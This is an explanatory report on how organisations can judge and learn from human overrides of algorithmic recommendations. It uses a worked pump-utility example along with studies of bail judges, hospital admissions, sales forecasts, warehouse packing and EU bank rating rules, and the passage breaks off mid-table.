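Operators can learn from their overrides only if somebody can tell them which ones were right. Waiting to see what happens is often not enough, because the value of an override is the difference between the outcomes of the action taken and the action rejected, and only the first outcome ever happens. Statisticians call this the problem of selective labels, because a label, the known outcome of a case, exists only for cases that people handled in a certain way.

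### What a serviced pump doesn't reveal

If a water utility leaves a pump running, it finds out within 30 days whether the pump fails, but once a crew takes the pump out of service and replaces the bearings, nobody can know whether it would have failed.

| System's advice | Operator's decision | Does the utility learn whether the pump would have failed? |
|---|---|---|
| Remove | Accepts and removes it | No |
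| Remove | Overrides and leaves it running | Yes |
| Leave running | Accepts and leaves it running | Yes |
| Leave running | Overrides and removes it | No |

In the invented figures used so far, operators left 60 pumps running against the system's advice, so the utility can estimate what those overrides were worth. At the costs given earlier (10 hours of work for a needless removal, 30 extra hours for a failure), the 49 pumps that kept running saved 490 hours, and the 11 that failed cost 330, which leaves the operators 160 hours ahead. The overrides for refitted sensors gained 260 hours, those marked "pump looks healthy" broke even, and those for lack of a crew lost 100. (This assumes that removal would have prevented every failure.)

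The 140 accepted recommendations are much harder to judge because the log doesn't show how many of the removed pumps would have failed. If 20 would have failed, removing them saved 600 hours but removing the other 120 wasted 1,200, so the operators accepted far too often. If 50 would have failed, removing them saved 1,500 hours and removing the other 90 wasted 900, so accepting was a good policy.

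Even a known outcome is weak evidence of whether a single override was right. At these costs, an operator is right to leave a pump running if its true chance of failure is 10%, but one in ten such pumps will fail anyway. Most of the methods below are therefore used to judge groups of overrides, or the people who made them.

### Why overridden and accepted cases don't compare

The simplest comparison, between failures after overridden and accepted recommendations, is unfair because accepting a recommendation put the pump in the workshop, where it couldn't fail. Eleven of the 60 overridden recommendations ended in a failure, and none of the 140 accepted ones did.

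Other comparisons mislead less obviously. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studies bail decisions in a large mid-Atlantic city in the United States, where an algorithm recommends releasing or detaining each defendant before trial. Defendants whom judges released against the algorithm's advice were 14.8 percentage points more likely to miss court or be rearrested than those whom judges released in line with it. The algorithm had already rated the first group as riskier, so this gap alone doesn't show that the overrides were mistakes. It also doesn't show whether the judges released the safest of the defendants the algorithm advised detaining, or what the people they detained would have done if released.

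Hospitals face the same difficulty. If doctors depart from a standard treatment mainly for frail patients, those patients will tend to do badly whether or not the doctors were right. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that early work on their deployment attributed outcomes to actions "naively", in ways that would not pass a review of cause and effect.

A common remedy is to adjust for recorded differences by comparing overridden and accepted cases that match on factors such as score, age and medical history. This works if the record contains everything that influenced both the decision and the outcome. That assumption is doubtful for overrides, because people often override based on information the system doesn't have. For example, an analyst who matched pumps on their vibration readings would pair a pump that really is shaking with one whose refitted sensor reads high. If operators record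 the refit, the analyst can at least adjust for it.

Analysts can also calculate the best and worst cases without making assumptions, but the range may be too wide to be useful. Angelova and colleagues first supposed that none of the detained defendants would have missed court or been rearrested if released, then that all of them would have. Under these bounds, the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm could be anything from 0% to 98%.

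### Judges who get their cases by rota

Angelova and colleagues got a much narrower answer by using the way the court assigns cases. The court runs day and night with judges on rotating shifts, so people arrested at the same time and place get a judge almost at random. The data covered 37,855 cases and 62 judges between October 2016 and March 2020. Judges overrode 12% of the recommendations to release and 54% of those to detain, or 18% overall.

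Some judges released little more than 70% of defendants and others over 95%. Because all the judges got a similar mix of defendants, the results of the most lenient ones come close to showing what would happen if the court released everybody. The researchers plotted each judge's release rate against the share of released defendants who missed court or were rearrested, drew a line through the points and extended it to a release rate of 100%, which gave an estimated misconduct rate of 14.7% for all defendants. They repeated this for defendants at or below each of several risk scores to estimate how the algorithm would have performed at different release rates.

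They then compared each judge with the algorithm at that judge's own release rate, which separates skill from strictness. A judge who ranks defendants' risk exactly as the algorithm does, but releases more of them, will override it often and still match it in this comparison. A judge can do better or worse than the algorithm only by disagreeing with it about which defendants are riskier.

About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm. On average, their decisions raised misconduct among released defendants by 2.4 percentage points, an increase of 15%. An estimated 69% (with a standard error of 14 points) would have done better by releasing the same number of people at random. Among the people the judges released, 15.9% missed court or were rearrested, more than the 14.7% estimated for all defendants. The judges released 83% of defendants, so if both figures are right, only about 9%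 of the people they detained would have missed court or been rearrested if released. That 9% is rough, because a one-point error in the 14.7% would move it by about six points.

The other 10% of judges beat the algorithm. They had about as many years of experience as their colleagues, overrode the algorithm about as often, and did so for defendants who looked similar on paper. Former police officers were less likely to be among them. The difference seems to lie in how judges used information that the algorithm lacked. In a survey, the better judges gave more weight to defendants' mental health, substance abuse and financial resources, while the weaker judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also detained more low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which another defendant had been arrested for a serious violent offence while on release. Angelova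 and colleagues call this evidence suggestive.

The method depends on extending the line correctly. When the researchers extended it only as far as the most lenient judge and assumed best and worst cases beyond that, they still found that at least 87% of judges did worse than the algorithm. The method also depends on judges having the goal that the researchers measured. The law in this city allows judges to consider only the risk of misconduct, and the results were similar when the researchers counted only missed court dates or only violent rearrests. Few workplaces have such a narrow goal. A pump operator, for example, may have to weigh the risk of a breakdown against low water pressure at a hospital.

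The 90% figure shouldn't be applied to other kinds of work. These judges generally made up their minds from a written report before a hearing that lasted less than five minutes, and they typically asked the defendant no questions, so they had little chance to learn anything the report left out. An operator who can walk over to the pump, or a doctor who can talk to the patient, has a better chance of doing so.

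The version of *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* that later appeared in the *Review of Economic Studies* has the same headline figures. Other evidence on bail is less favourable to algorithms. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael and Greiner, 2024) reports a randomised trial in which a risk tool's recommendations did not make judges' decisions about cash bail more accurate, and replacing the judge with the tool's score would have made them worse. This doesn't strictly contradict the other study, because the trial scored decisions as correct or incorrect, so a tool can score worse than the judge by being stricter or more lenient. But it is a good reason not to assume that any algorithm will make better decisions than any court. *Man and machine* (Dyevre, 2026), a review of research on AI in criminal courts, finds that such tools have so far had at most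 modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions.

A falling override rate also doesn't show that decisions are getting better. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges facing re-election followed recommendations to detain much more often just before the vote, but defendants' misconduct changed little.

An organisation that wants to hold individuals to account should be especially careful. The bail data contained about 610 cases per judge, and judges who did well in the first half of their cases tended to do well in the second, so the differences were not just luck. But the estimates were generally too imprecise to show how well any particular judge performed. A utility with 60 overrides a year has far too few to rank its operators this way.

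### Does the person know something the model doesn't?

A person can be less accurate than a model and still have useful information that the model lacks. *Auditing for Human Expertise* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2023) proposes checking for this by testing whether the human decision still predicts the outcome among cases that the model can't tell apart.

One test of whether doctors know something beyond the model's inputs uses pairs of patients who are identical on all those inputs. Suppose a doctor admits one patient and sends the other home, and only the admitted patient turns out to have needed hospital care. Swapping the two decisions would have made both wrong. One such pair could be luck, so the test uses hundreds. An analyst counts the errors in the real decisions, then tosses a coin for each pair to decide whether to swap its two decisions, and counts again. The analyst repeats this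 1,000 times and checks how often the shuffled decisions did as well as the real ones. This should happen often if the doctors knew nothing beyond the model's inputs.

In symbols, the hypothesis under test is

*Y ⊥ Ŷ | X*

Here *X* is the model's inputs, *Ŷ* the human decision and *Y* the outcome. The hypothesis is that, once *X* is known, *Ŷ* adds no information about *Y*.

Alur and colleagues applied the test to 3,617 patients who came to three American hospitals with bleeding in the stomach or bowel. Doctors often assess such patients with the Glasgow-Blatchford score, a risk score based on nine facts such as blood pressure and pulse. The doctors admitted 86% of the patients, but only about 42% of all the patients needed urgent treatment, died within 30 days or returned after being sent home. A rule that admitted everyone with a score above 1 would have been right for 60% of patients,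 compared with 55% for the doctors, and would have caught 98% of those who needed admission, compared with 99% for the doctors.

Although those figures favor the score, the doctors evidently knew something that its nine inputs left out. The researchers found 500 pairs of patients with identical inputs and swapped the decisions within each pair. In most pairs, this didn't change the number of errors, usually because both patients had been admitted. It changed the number in 23 pairs, and in 21 of those it added errors. If the doctors had no extra information, a swap in each of the 23 would be equally likely to add or remove errors, and 21 or more would get worse only about once in 30,000 tries. The missing information may have been whether a patient was taking blood thinners, which the score ignores but a doctor can ask about.

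The result means that no model trained on those nine inputs alone could capture everything the doctors knew. It doesn't mean that the doctors' decisions should stand, but it gives the hospital reason to find out what the inputs missed and record it, or to combine the doctors' judgment with the score.

Alur and colleagues warn that the test does not allow for decisions that change the outcome. They reduced the problem of selective labels by choosing a setting where a specialist, not the emergency doctor, usually decides whether an admitted patient needs urgent treatment, and where the data show which discharged patients came back. Still, an inpatient may get a procedure that a similar patient at home would have managed without, which alone would make the doctors' admissions look well informed. Small samples also weaken the test. With only 100 pairs, five swaps made things worse and one made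 things better, which is not enough to rule out chance.

Identical cases are rare when a model has hundreds of inputs, but an analyst can instead pair cases with the same predicted risk. At the utility, the analyst would look for two pumps with the same score, one the operator left running and one the operator removed. Nobody can observe whether the removed pump would have failed if left running, so a technician would have to inspect it in the workshop and record whether it was close to failing, ideally without knowing the score or what the operator thought.

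The utility could also check the reasons in a similar way. Among the overridden pumps, 1 of the 30 with refitted sensors failed, compared with 10 of the other 30, although the two groups had about the same average score. If the individual scores were also similar, a gap that wide would arise by chance less than 1% of the time. The operators who recorded a refit gave the utility information the model didn't have.

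### Forecasts, where both answers get a score

Selective labels are less of a problem when the choice between the software's answer and a person's barely affects the outcome. If the software forecasts sales of 600 units, a planner raises the forecast to 650, and customers buy 580, the software was wrong by 20 and the planner by 70. Comparing the two forecasts doesn't require a rota or an experiment.

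This makes sales forecasting one of the best sources of evidence on overrides. For *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments*, Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues (2009) collected more than 60,000 forecasts from four companies. On average, staff adjustments improved accuracy at three of them. Larger adjustments tended to help more, while small ones often made forecasts less accurate. Upward adjustments were much less likely to help than downward ones, and more likely to be in the wrong direction.

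An earlier version, *Producing more efficient demand forecasts* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2006), gives the errors for the three manufacturers as a percentage of actual sales.

| Direction of adjustment | Average error before | Average error after | Median error before | Median error after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upward | 29.1% | 39.6% | 20.2% | 17.6% |
| Downward | 46.9% | 26.6% | 20.7% | 15.7% |

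Upward adjustments slightly reduced the median error, but some missed so badly that the average error rose. Whether the adjustments seem worth making therefore depends on which measure an organisation uses, and the right measure depends on whether a few huge mistakes do more harm than many small ones.

Fildes and Goodwin suggest that people make large adjustments only when they have good information, because doing so takes nerve. Many small adjustments seemed to come from people who wanted to show that they were doing their job. Fildes and Goodwin blame the problems with upward adjustments on optimism, encouraged by colleagues in sales and marketing. They calculate that if the manufacturers had allowed only downward adjustments, staff would have cut the average error by over 20 percentage points instead of 3.6.

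The results looked far worse at the fourth company, a retailer, where upward adjustments doubled the average error from 32% to 65%. The researchers found that forecasters there were often estimating how much stock the company needed to avoid running out, rather than likely sales. A forecaster might expect to sell 500 units and enter 550 to be safe. Scoring that figure against sales is unfair, but the forecasters had never defined what they were forecasting, and other managers could easily have misread it. To judge whether an override was right, people need to know what the person who made it was trying to achieve.

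Sales figures can also understate demand. If a shop stocks 500 units and customers would have bought 550, its records show sales of 500, so a forecast of 500 looks perfect.

None of the four companies recorded the reasons for adjustments effectively, although 69% of the companies in a separate survey claimed to do so. Fildes and colleagues therefore had to use the size of an adjustment as a rough measure of how reliable the planner's information was. This worked fairly well. At the manufacturers, 74% of the larger upward adjustments were in the right direction, compared with 55% of the smaller ones. But a planner with a signed customer order and a planner with a hunch may both add 20%, and an analyst could tell the two adjustments apart only if the planners had recorded their reasons.

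### Experiments, second opinions and written predictions

An organisation can sometimes run an experiment to find out whether overrides improve results. Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020), in *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power*, worked with a car-parts retailer whose merchants could override a data-driven tool. The overrides reduced profitability by 5.77% on average. However, the merchants did better than the tool for products whose sales were still growing, and worse for mature and declining products. The tool may have had too little sales history for the newer products, while the merchants knew the market. A retailer with these results could let merchants override the tool only for growing products, rather than banning overrides or allowing them all.

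The water utility could run a small experiment. When an operator wants to override a borderline recommendation, the software could decide at random whether the override takes effect. The operators would have wanted to override in both groups, so the difference in average cost between the groups would be a fair estimate of what such overrides are worth. The utility would have to restrict this to cases where either action is safe, and operators might take less care over a decision that could be cancelled at random. The trial that Ben-Michael and Greiner describe randomised whether the judge received a recommendation. That design tests whether the tool helps people decide, but not whether they are right when they override it.

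Where experiments are too risky, a second person can review a random sample of cases, including ones where the first person accepted the recommendation. The reviewer should see neither the first person's decision nor the recommendation, which may well influence their judgment. Albright's *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* compared bail cases in which judges received a recommendation with cases in which they didn't, and found that lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 30% to 40% in marginal cases.

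Blind review assumes that the reviewer has the same information as the person who made the original decision and is at least as good a judge. A reviewer with only the sensor data would probably tell the operator to remove the pump with the refitted sensor, and would be wrong. The file therefore has to record the refit but leave out what the operator concluded from it. Two reviewers may also agree because they made the same mistake, so the organisation should compare their verdicts with outcomes whenever it can.

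The easiest method is to have the person write down a prediction when they override the recommendation. For pump 14, the operator predicted a handheld reading below 3 mm/s. Checking the prediction tests the stated reason if the result would have been different had the reason been wrong. It doesn't fully test the decision, because the pump could have another fault.

Operators could also write down their own estimate of the chance of failure, and the utility could score it against the system's. One standard score is the squared difference between the predicted probability and the result, counting a failure as 1 and no failure as 0, so lower scores are better. Suppose the system gives a pump a 38% chance of failing and the operator gives it 10%. If the pump survives, the operator scores 0.01 and the system 0.14. If it fails, the operator scores 0.81 and the system 0.38. A confident mistake raises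 the average a lot, so an operator can't get a good average just by always writing a low number. However, the comparison covers only pumps that stayed in service, so it doesn't measure how well operators judge the ones they remove.

### Which fields each method needs

| Method | Main assumption | Fields the record must contain |
|---|---|---|
| Adjusting for recorded differences | The record includes everything that influenced both the decision and the outcome | Inputs, score, reason, action, outcome |
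| Random assignment to stricter and more lenient people | Everybody gets a similar mix of cases and has the same goal | Who decided, when, how the case reached them, score, action, outcome |
| Test for human information | The decision didn't change the outcome, which is known for both cases in a pair | Inputs or score, model version, decision, outcome |
| Scoring both forecasts | Both forecasts are of the same quantity | Original forecast, changed forecast, what the person was estimating, actual result |
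| Randomising whether an override takes effect | People override as they normally would | Intended action, result of the coin toss, actual action, outcome |
| Blind second review | The reviewer has the same facts and judges at least as well | Inputs at the time, operational knowledge, and the recommendation and decision stored separately so that they can be hidden |
| Written prediction | The result would differ if the reason were wrong | Prediction, due date, measured result |

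Adjustment for recorded differences, random assignment and the test for human information all need records of accepted recommendations as well as overrides. Blind review needs them too if it covers acceptances. A written prediction can test a single override without them.

Organisations are most likely to leave out the field that records how a case reached the person who decided it. A staff number and a time don't show whether supervisors quietly gave the difficult pumps to the most experienced operator, which would make that operator's overrides look worse than they are. Recording whether the case came by rota, by choice or by referral takes one click, and without it nobody can later tell whether the assignment was close to random.

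## How does a recorded reason become a change in the system?

If the utility checks its overrides and concludes that the operators who blamed refitted sensors were mostly right, it still has to decide what to change. The table lists eight possible responses, slightly extending the remedies Singh and colleagues give for their five causes of overrides.

| Response | Kind of reason that justifies it | Who should approve it |
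|---|---|---|
| Correct a faulty input | A reading or record is wrong ("sensor reads high since the refit") | Whoever is responsible for that data |
| Add a missing variable | Staff keep relying on a fact the system doesn't receive | The model's owner, and a privacy officer if the fact is personal |
| Add an exception | The recommendation is wrong for a type of case that staff can describe | An expert in the work, with the model's owner |
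| Move a threshold | Staff believe the probability but weigh the costs differently | The manager who answers for both kinds of error |
| Recalibrate or retrain | Predictions are wrong across many cases whose inputs were correct | The model's owner, after someone else has tested the new version |
| Change a protocol or budget | Staff agree with the advice but a rule or shortage stops them | The manager in charge of the rule or the money |
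| Train or support staff | Staff lack skill or confidence, or their overrides mostly turn out badly | The line manager |
| Do nothing | The case was a one-off, or the reason didn't survive a check | The reviewer, who records why |

The right-hand column is a suggestion, based on the idea that whoever approves a change should be answerable for the harm if it goes wrong. An engineer can calculate the best threshold for removing pumps once somebody has put a number on the harm of leaving a town without water, but the engineer shouldn't be the one to choose that number.

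One recorded reason can suggest several fixes. For the refitted sensors, the crew could check each sensor after fitting it, the engineers could feed refit dates into the model, or they could add an exception. Checking the sensors is best because it corrects the reading for everybody who uses it. Adding refit dates takes longest because the model has to learn from past cases how a refit matters, and the utility sees only a few dozen a year. An exception could take effect tomorrow, but somebody has to remember to remove it.

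Teams should fix data faults before retraining the model. Otherwise, readings from the refitted sensors may train it to treat high vibration as fairly harmless in every pump. A bank should likewise fix data faults before recalibrating its default probabilities.

Training can consist of little more than clearer feedback. According to IESE Business School, most managers at the clothing retailer Zara were more likely to override a pricing tool when they had too many recommendations to check. Zara later revised its dashboards to give managers revenue feedback that was easier to interpret, and those who had most often overridden the tool began to follow it more. A company would still want to know whether the prices improved.

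Sometimes the evidence supports restricting overrides instead of changing the system. Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues ran field experiments at Zalando, an online fashion retailer, that blocked staff from changing prices set by an algorithm. The first experiment suggested that human changes can hurt commercial results, and that blocking them makes sense for products where the algorithm is expected to do especially well. The effects varied between products, so the researchers ran a second experiment with 650,000 products in eight countries.

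### Ripple-down rules

Adding an exception is the response that follows a recorded reason most closely. An established method for doing this is ripple-down rules, which Compton and Jansen developed around 1990 for systems made of explicit rules. Large rule systems were hard to maintain because the rules interacted, so a correction for one case could change the conclusion for others. With ripple-down rules, an expert adds a correction only when the system has given a wrong conclusion in a real case, and attaches it to the rule that went wrong.

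To see how it works, imagine that the utility used rules instead of a learned model, and that the first was:

*Rule 1: if vibration is above 7 mm/s, recommend removal.*

An engineer wrote a rule in January after pump 6 turned out to have a worn bearing, and the system stored pump 6 as the case that prompted the rule. In March, the rule applied to pump 14, and the operator rejected the recommendation. The system then displayed the two pumps side by side.

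| | Pump 6 (January) | Pump 14 (March) |
|---|---|---|
| Vibration | 8.1 mm/s | 7.4 mm/s |
| Temperature | 81°C | 58°C |
| Sensor refitted and not yet checked | No | Yes |

The operator has to pick a difference that justifies a different conclusion. The operator picks the refit, and the system adds:

*Rule 2 (exception to rule 1): if the sensor has been refitted and not yet checked, recommend a handheld reading.*

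Pump 6 keeps its old recommendation because nobody refitted its sensor. The system checks rule 2 only when rule 1 applies, so the operator doesn't need to read the other rules or worry about affecting them.

In May, pump 22 has high vibration, a newly refitted sensor and a temperature of 84°C. Rule 1 applies, then rule 2, so the system recommends a handheld reading. An engineer objects that an overheating pump can't wait. This time the system displays pump 14, the case behind rule 2, and the engineer picks temperature as the relevant difference. This creates rule 3, an exception to the exception, which recommends removal if the pump is hotter than 75°C. A new case "ripples down" through these layers until no further exception applies.

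The method also suits the way people give reasons. Compton and Jansen argued that experts justify a conclusion instead of explaining how they reached it, and that the justification depends on the context. "Why is this pump different from pump 6?" is much easier to answer than "How do you judge pumps?", and a computer is more likely to be able to use the answer.

A wrong reason can still get through. If the operator had picked "temperature below 70°C", the system would have accepted the exception, because pump 6 ran hot and would have kept its recommendation. The system would then recommend a handheld reading and a delay for a cool pump whose bearing was starting to wear, when that pump needed removal. Nobody would discover the error until someone rejected the advice for such a pump, which would create another exception. The error affects only cases under one rule, but the system protects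 only the earlier cases it has stored. A utility with a complete log can extend that protection by running every past case through the new rule and showing the operator any whose recommendation would change.

The operator might pick temperature simply because the refit isn't on the screen. If the crew records refits only on paper, the system can't list them as a difference, and the method will encourage people to choose the closest difference it does list.

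Pathology laboratories have used ripple-down rules in daily work. PEIRS, which automated the interpretation of chemical pathology reports, acquired more than 950 rules in its first nine months of operation, or about 24 a week. The rules covered thyroid tests, arterial blood gases and other tests. A staff pathologist did all the maintenance as part of his routine duties and needed no programming skills. An Australian company, Pacific Knowledge Systems, built the same method into LabWizard, the best-known expert system in Australian laboratories.

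The PEIRS figures are good evidence that one expert can keep up with the corrections, though a count of rules doesn't measure how many of the reports were right. The count may also be a sign of repeated work, because an exception applies only beneath its own rule. If the utility had a second rule that used the same vibration sensor, someone would have to enter the refit again under that rule.

The utility's actual system is a learned model, so it has no rule 1 to attach an exception to. The utility could treat the model's recommendation as the top rule and put exceptions under it. The comparison case would be an earlier pump that had a similar score and really was failing. The engineers would have to recheck the exceptions whenever they retrained the model.

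### Why a distinguishing feature teaches more than a corrected answer

Most machine learning uses only corrected answers. For example, the system predicts "remove", a person records that "leave running" was right, and the system adjusts. *Learning from discriminative feature feedback* (Dasgupta, Dey and colleagues, 2018) analyses what a system gains if the person also names a feature that distinguishes the case from an earlier one.

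Their example is a system that classifies animals. Given a seahorse, it predicts "mammal" and shows a horse as a similar animal it has processed before. The person replies that a seahorse is a fish and that it lives in water. Living in water only has to separate a group of fish that includes seahorses from a group of mammals that includes horses. It doesn't separate all fish from all mammals, since whales live in water too.

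In the formal model, every case belongs to one of *m* groups, which the learner can't see. All the cases in a group have the same correct answer. For any two groups with different answers, some yes-or-no feature is true of every case in one and false of every case in the other. When the learner makes a mistake, the person supplies the right answer and such a feature, written *φ*.

The learner stores some of the cases it has seen and keeps a list of conditions, *C*, for each. A new case that meets all the conditions for a stored case *x̂* gets the same answer as *x̂*. If that answer is wrong, the learner adds a condition that *φ* must be absent:

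*C[x̂] := C[x̂] ∧ ¬φ*

In the pump example, this method would add "and the sensor is not newly refitted" to the conditions attached to pump 6. This narrows the rule itself, whereas ripple-down rules would add an exception beneath it.

The main result is that the learner makes at most *m*² mistakes, where *m* is the number of groups, however many features there are. Each mistake adds one condition to one list. No list needs more than *m* conditions, because each correction to it excludes a whole group. There is at most one list per group, so the lists contain at most *m*² conditions in total. If the pumps fell into five such groups, the learner would make at most 25 mistakes, whether the utility recorded 20 facts about each pump or 20,000.

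An invented example shows why the feature matters. Suppose pumps 6 and 14 differ in 256 recorded facts, only one of which affects the right answer. A learner told only "leave running" has 256 possible explanations. Even if each later mistake ruled out half of them, it could make eight more mistakes before finding the right one. A learner told "the sensor was refitted" has the right one after a single mistake. With unlimited facts, the first learner might never find it. Bar Oz, Lechner and Sabato (2025), in *Discriminative Feature Feedback with General Teacher Classes*, prove that the gap can be this extreme by constructing a problem where a learner with feature feedback makes at most one mistake, while a learner given only answers has no finite limit on its mistakes.

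These are worst-case guarantees, and the experimental evidence is thin. Dasgupta and colleagues tested their method on 101 animals, with 21 features and seven classes. In the run they report, it made 14 mistakes before reaching a correct set of rules. No people took part, and the software chose each distinguishing feature at random from those that fitted.

A NIPS reviewer of *Learning from discriminative feature feedback* (2018) worried that the method seems to "shift the entire effort" of building the model to the user. The objection is fair if an organisation has to hire people to name features. It matters less for overrides, where the operator who typed "crew refitted the vibration sensor" has already named the feature.

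A bigger problem is that the 2018 method assumes the person never makes a mistake. It never removes a condition, so one wrong reason does lasting harm. If the operator wrongly gives "normal temperature" as the reason, the rule based on pump 6 will stop applying to any pump at normal temperature, including those with worn bearings.

Dasgupta and Sabato (2020), in *Robust Learning from Discriminative Feature Feedback*, allow for such errors. Their learner counts how often people have given each feature against a rule, and changes the rule only after more than *s* reports of the same one. Here *s* is the largest number of misleading cases expected to support the same change. The learner also deletes rules that have gathered too many conditions or too many conflicting reasons. If at most *k* cases are misleading in total, the number of mistakes is at most

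*(m + k)((s + 1)(m − 1) + k + 2)*

With five groups, three misleading cases and *s* = 1, the limit is 104 mistakes, compared with 25 with a perfect teacher. The limit is higher because the system waits for a second report before changing anything.

The utility could adopt the same policy by changing a rule only after two operators have independently given the same reason. That protects against one person's slip, but it won't help if both clicked the first option on the list, so *s* has to be higher where people share a bad habit. Bar Oz and colleagues prove that, for some problems that are easy to learn from a perfect teacher, no method can bring the average loss from a fallible teacher's errors down to zero, even over a very long run.

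### Predicting the override

A system can also learn from overrides without asking for reasons. *Predicting Human Discretion to Adjust Algorithmic Prescription* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) studied warehouses of the Chinese retailer Alibaba, where an algorithm tells workers which items to pack in which box, and in what order, so that each box is as full as possible. Workers overrode it on 5.8% of packages, usually by switching to a larger box, and this slowed packing.

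Sun and colleagues distinguish two types of departure from the algorithm's instructions. In an "information deviation", the worker knows something the algorithm doesn't and has a better solution. In a "complexity deviation", the worker is unable or unwilling to carry out the instructions exactly. For example, the prescribed box may be big enough in theory, but fitting everything in may take more time and patience than the worker has.

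The researchers trained a model to predict which packages workers were likely to move to a larger box. For those "targeted packages", a new version of the algorithm prescribed a larger box from the start, according to Olin Blog (2021), which is published by the business school where one of the researchers works.

Sun and colleagues tested the new algorithm in a two-week randomised experiment in 2018, with 757 workers and 782,360 packages. They randomly assigned orders, rather than workers, to the new algorithm or to Alibaba's original one. Among targeted packages, workers switched to a larger box 29.5% of the time under the original algorithm and 23.8% under the new one. Average packing time for these packages was 4.5% lower under the new algorithm. Larger boxes may cost more, but according to Olin Blog, the time saved was worth more than the cardboard, and the new algorithm could save Alibaba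 over $2.6 million a year.

These effects apply to the packages the model singled out, so the improvement across the whole warehouse would be smaller. Workers still rejected the prescribed box for nearly a quarter of these packages. The evidence is nevertheless much stronger than for most uses of override data, because the experiment had a fair comparison group and measured packing time as well as agreement.

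This method doesn't use reasons, so wrong ones can't affect it, but it also can't distinguish good overrides from bad ones. This did little harm in the warehouse, because a larger box costs little and the researchers could immediately see whether packing got faster. The risk would be greater at the pump utility. A model trained to predict overrides would learn that operators leave pumps running when no crew is available, and the system might stop recommending removal on those days. Overrides would fall, but pumps would keep failing with no warning in the log. Systems that learn people's preferences directly from their overrides can fail in the same way.

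If the utility recorded the reasons for overrides, it could use the method more safely. It could anticipate overrides made because of a practical difficulty it is willing to accommodate, such as a removal scheduled for a shift change, and leave out those made because of a shortage it ought to fix.

### The review cycle

Somebody has to review the individual records and decide what to change. For a utility with 60 overrides a year, a review every few months is probably enough. The first step is to group the overrides, which Shahid and colleagues suggest doing by model version, type of task, policy, reviewer's role and tag, among other things. Grouping by version is especially useful because if a cluster begins with version 2.3, the update may well have caused it. Shahid and colleagues say the results could be used, for example, to clarify policies, train reviewers and redesign workflows, as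 well as to change the AI.

The next step is to form a hypothesis specific enough to be proved wrong, such as "Newly refitted sensors read too high, so the model overstates the risk for those pumps." "The model is unreliable with sensors" would be too vague. A technician could test the first hypothesis in an afternoon by comparing the sensors with handheld readings, and it would be wrong if the two matched.

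The engineers should then test the proposed change on cases they didn't use to design it. They could write the exception using records from January to August and test it on records from September to December. Suppose that in those last four months, operators left nine pumps with refitted sensors running against the system's advice, and none failed. If the model's average failure estimate of 30% had been right, there would have been only about a 4% chance of all nine surviving. That supports the hypothesis, but nine pumps are too few to justify ignoring vibration altogether, which is a good reason to recommend a handheld reading instead.

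The test should also include pumps that operators removed as advised. If workshop inspections show that one of them had a worn bearing as well as a refitted sensor, the exception would have delayed its removal, and the engineers should find out by how long.

An organization can release a change in stages. Shahid and colleagues' protocol gives an AI agent three modes: shadow, trial and production. In their example policy, the software only records the agent's actions in shadow mode, and a person fully reviews every output in trial mode. To move to the next mode, the agent must complete a minimum number of tasks, have no critical incidents or policy violations, and keep its override and rejection rates below set limits. People in specified roles must also sign off. The pump exception could go through similar stages, although a limit on the override rate gives managers a reason to discourage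 overrides during the test.

After release, the utility should check whether there are fewer overrides about refitted sensors, which made up 30 of the 60 overrides in the earlier example. If operators accept the handheld checks, the override rate could fall from 30% to 15%. The utility also has to look at the pumps, because a lower rate isn't enough by itself.

Failures are a poor measure here because only one of those 30 pumps failed, so an improvement might take years to show up. The utility would learn more from the number of healthy pumps that reach the workshop and from how often the handheld meter shows a sensor was at fault. Alibaba could get an answer in two weeks because it had hundreds of thousands of packages to divide between two algorithms. The utility has about 40 recommendations a year that involve refitted sensors, so splitting them at random would leave only about 20 in each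 group.

If operators keep overriding recommendations about refitted sensors, the engineers should ask them why before changing anything else. The crew may be entering refits a week late, so the exception never applies. The operators may not have heard about the change, or the refit may never have been their real reason for overriding.

Old exceptions need reviewing too. Once the crew starts checking every sensor during installation, rule 2 is no longer needed. But if the crew forgets to log a check, the rule will still apply and delay the removal of a pump whose bearing really is worn.

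## How do banks use override records to recalibrate their models?

The water utility can decide for itself what to do with its override log, but banks have less choice because their models help set how much capital they must hold. Capital is the bank's own money, from shareholders and past profits, and it absorbs losses when borrowers don't repay.

In the European Union, a bank can use its own models to help calculate how much capital it needs for its loans, if its supervisor agrees. A typical model scores a company on its accounts and payment history, then places it in a grade with borrowers of similar risk. Each grade has a probability of default (PD), the estimated chance that a borrower in it will default within a year. A lower PD usually means the bank needs less capital for the loan.

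An analyst may change a company's grade because they know it has just lost the customer who bought half its output, which won't appear in its accounts for months. But a lender who wants a loan to go through also has a motive to change a grade, so regulators want to know who changed it and why.

### What EU banks must record

Article 172(3) of *Regulation (EU) No 575/2013* (2013), known as the Capital Requirements Regulation, requires banks to document each override and the staff responsible. Banks must also analyse how the overridden loans performed, including a breakdown by responsible staff member.

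Under the EBA's guidelines, which took effect in January 2021, a bank should record the size of each override, the reason, the date, who made it and who approved it. Where possible, analysts should choose the reason from a fixed list. The bank should set a maximum override rate for each model and act if staff exceed it. It should also compare the model's performance before and after overrides.

The European Central Bank (ECB), which supervises the euro area's largest banks, explains how it interprets these rules in its guide to internal models. In the latest version, the ECB (2026) expects banks to keep every interim rating as well as the final one, and to record more information for larger overrides. Analysts should override only because of information about a borrower's creditworthiness that the model doesn't capture well. For example, a bank without enough data to include a material climate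 risk in its model should consider giving the affected borrowers a worse grade by hand.

The guide also helps define what to count. The ECB counts an override when the final grade differs from the one the model's fixed steps would produce. Automatic downgrades of borrowers who are more than 30 days late do not count. The ECB expects few overrides on loans to individuals, where the information is highly standardised, so most of what follows concerns lending to companies.

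### Why calibration comes after overrides

Under paragraph 89 of the EBA's guidelines, banks should take overrides into account before they match each grade's PD to the long-run average default rate. Suppose a model puts 1,000 borrowers in grade C and 400 in the riskier grade D, and analysts then move 100 from C to D.

| Group | Borrowers | Defaults | Default rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grade C before overrides | 1,000 | 20 | 2.0% |
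| Grade D before overrides | 400 | 20 | 5.0% |
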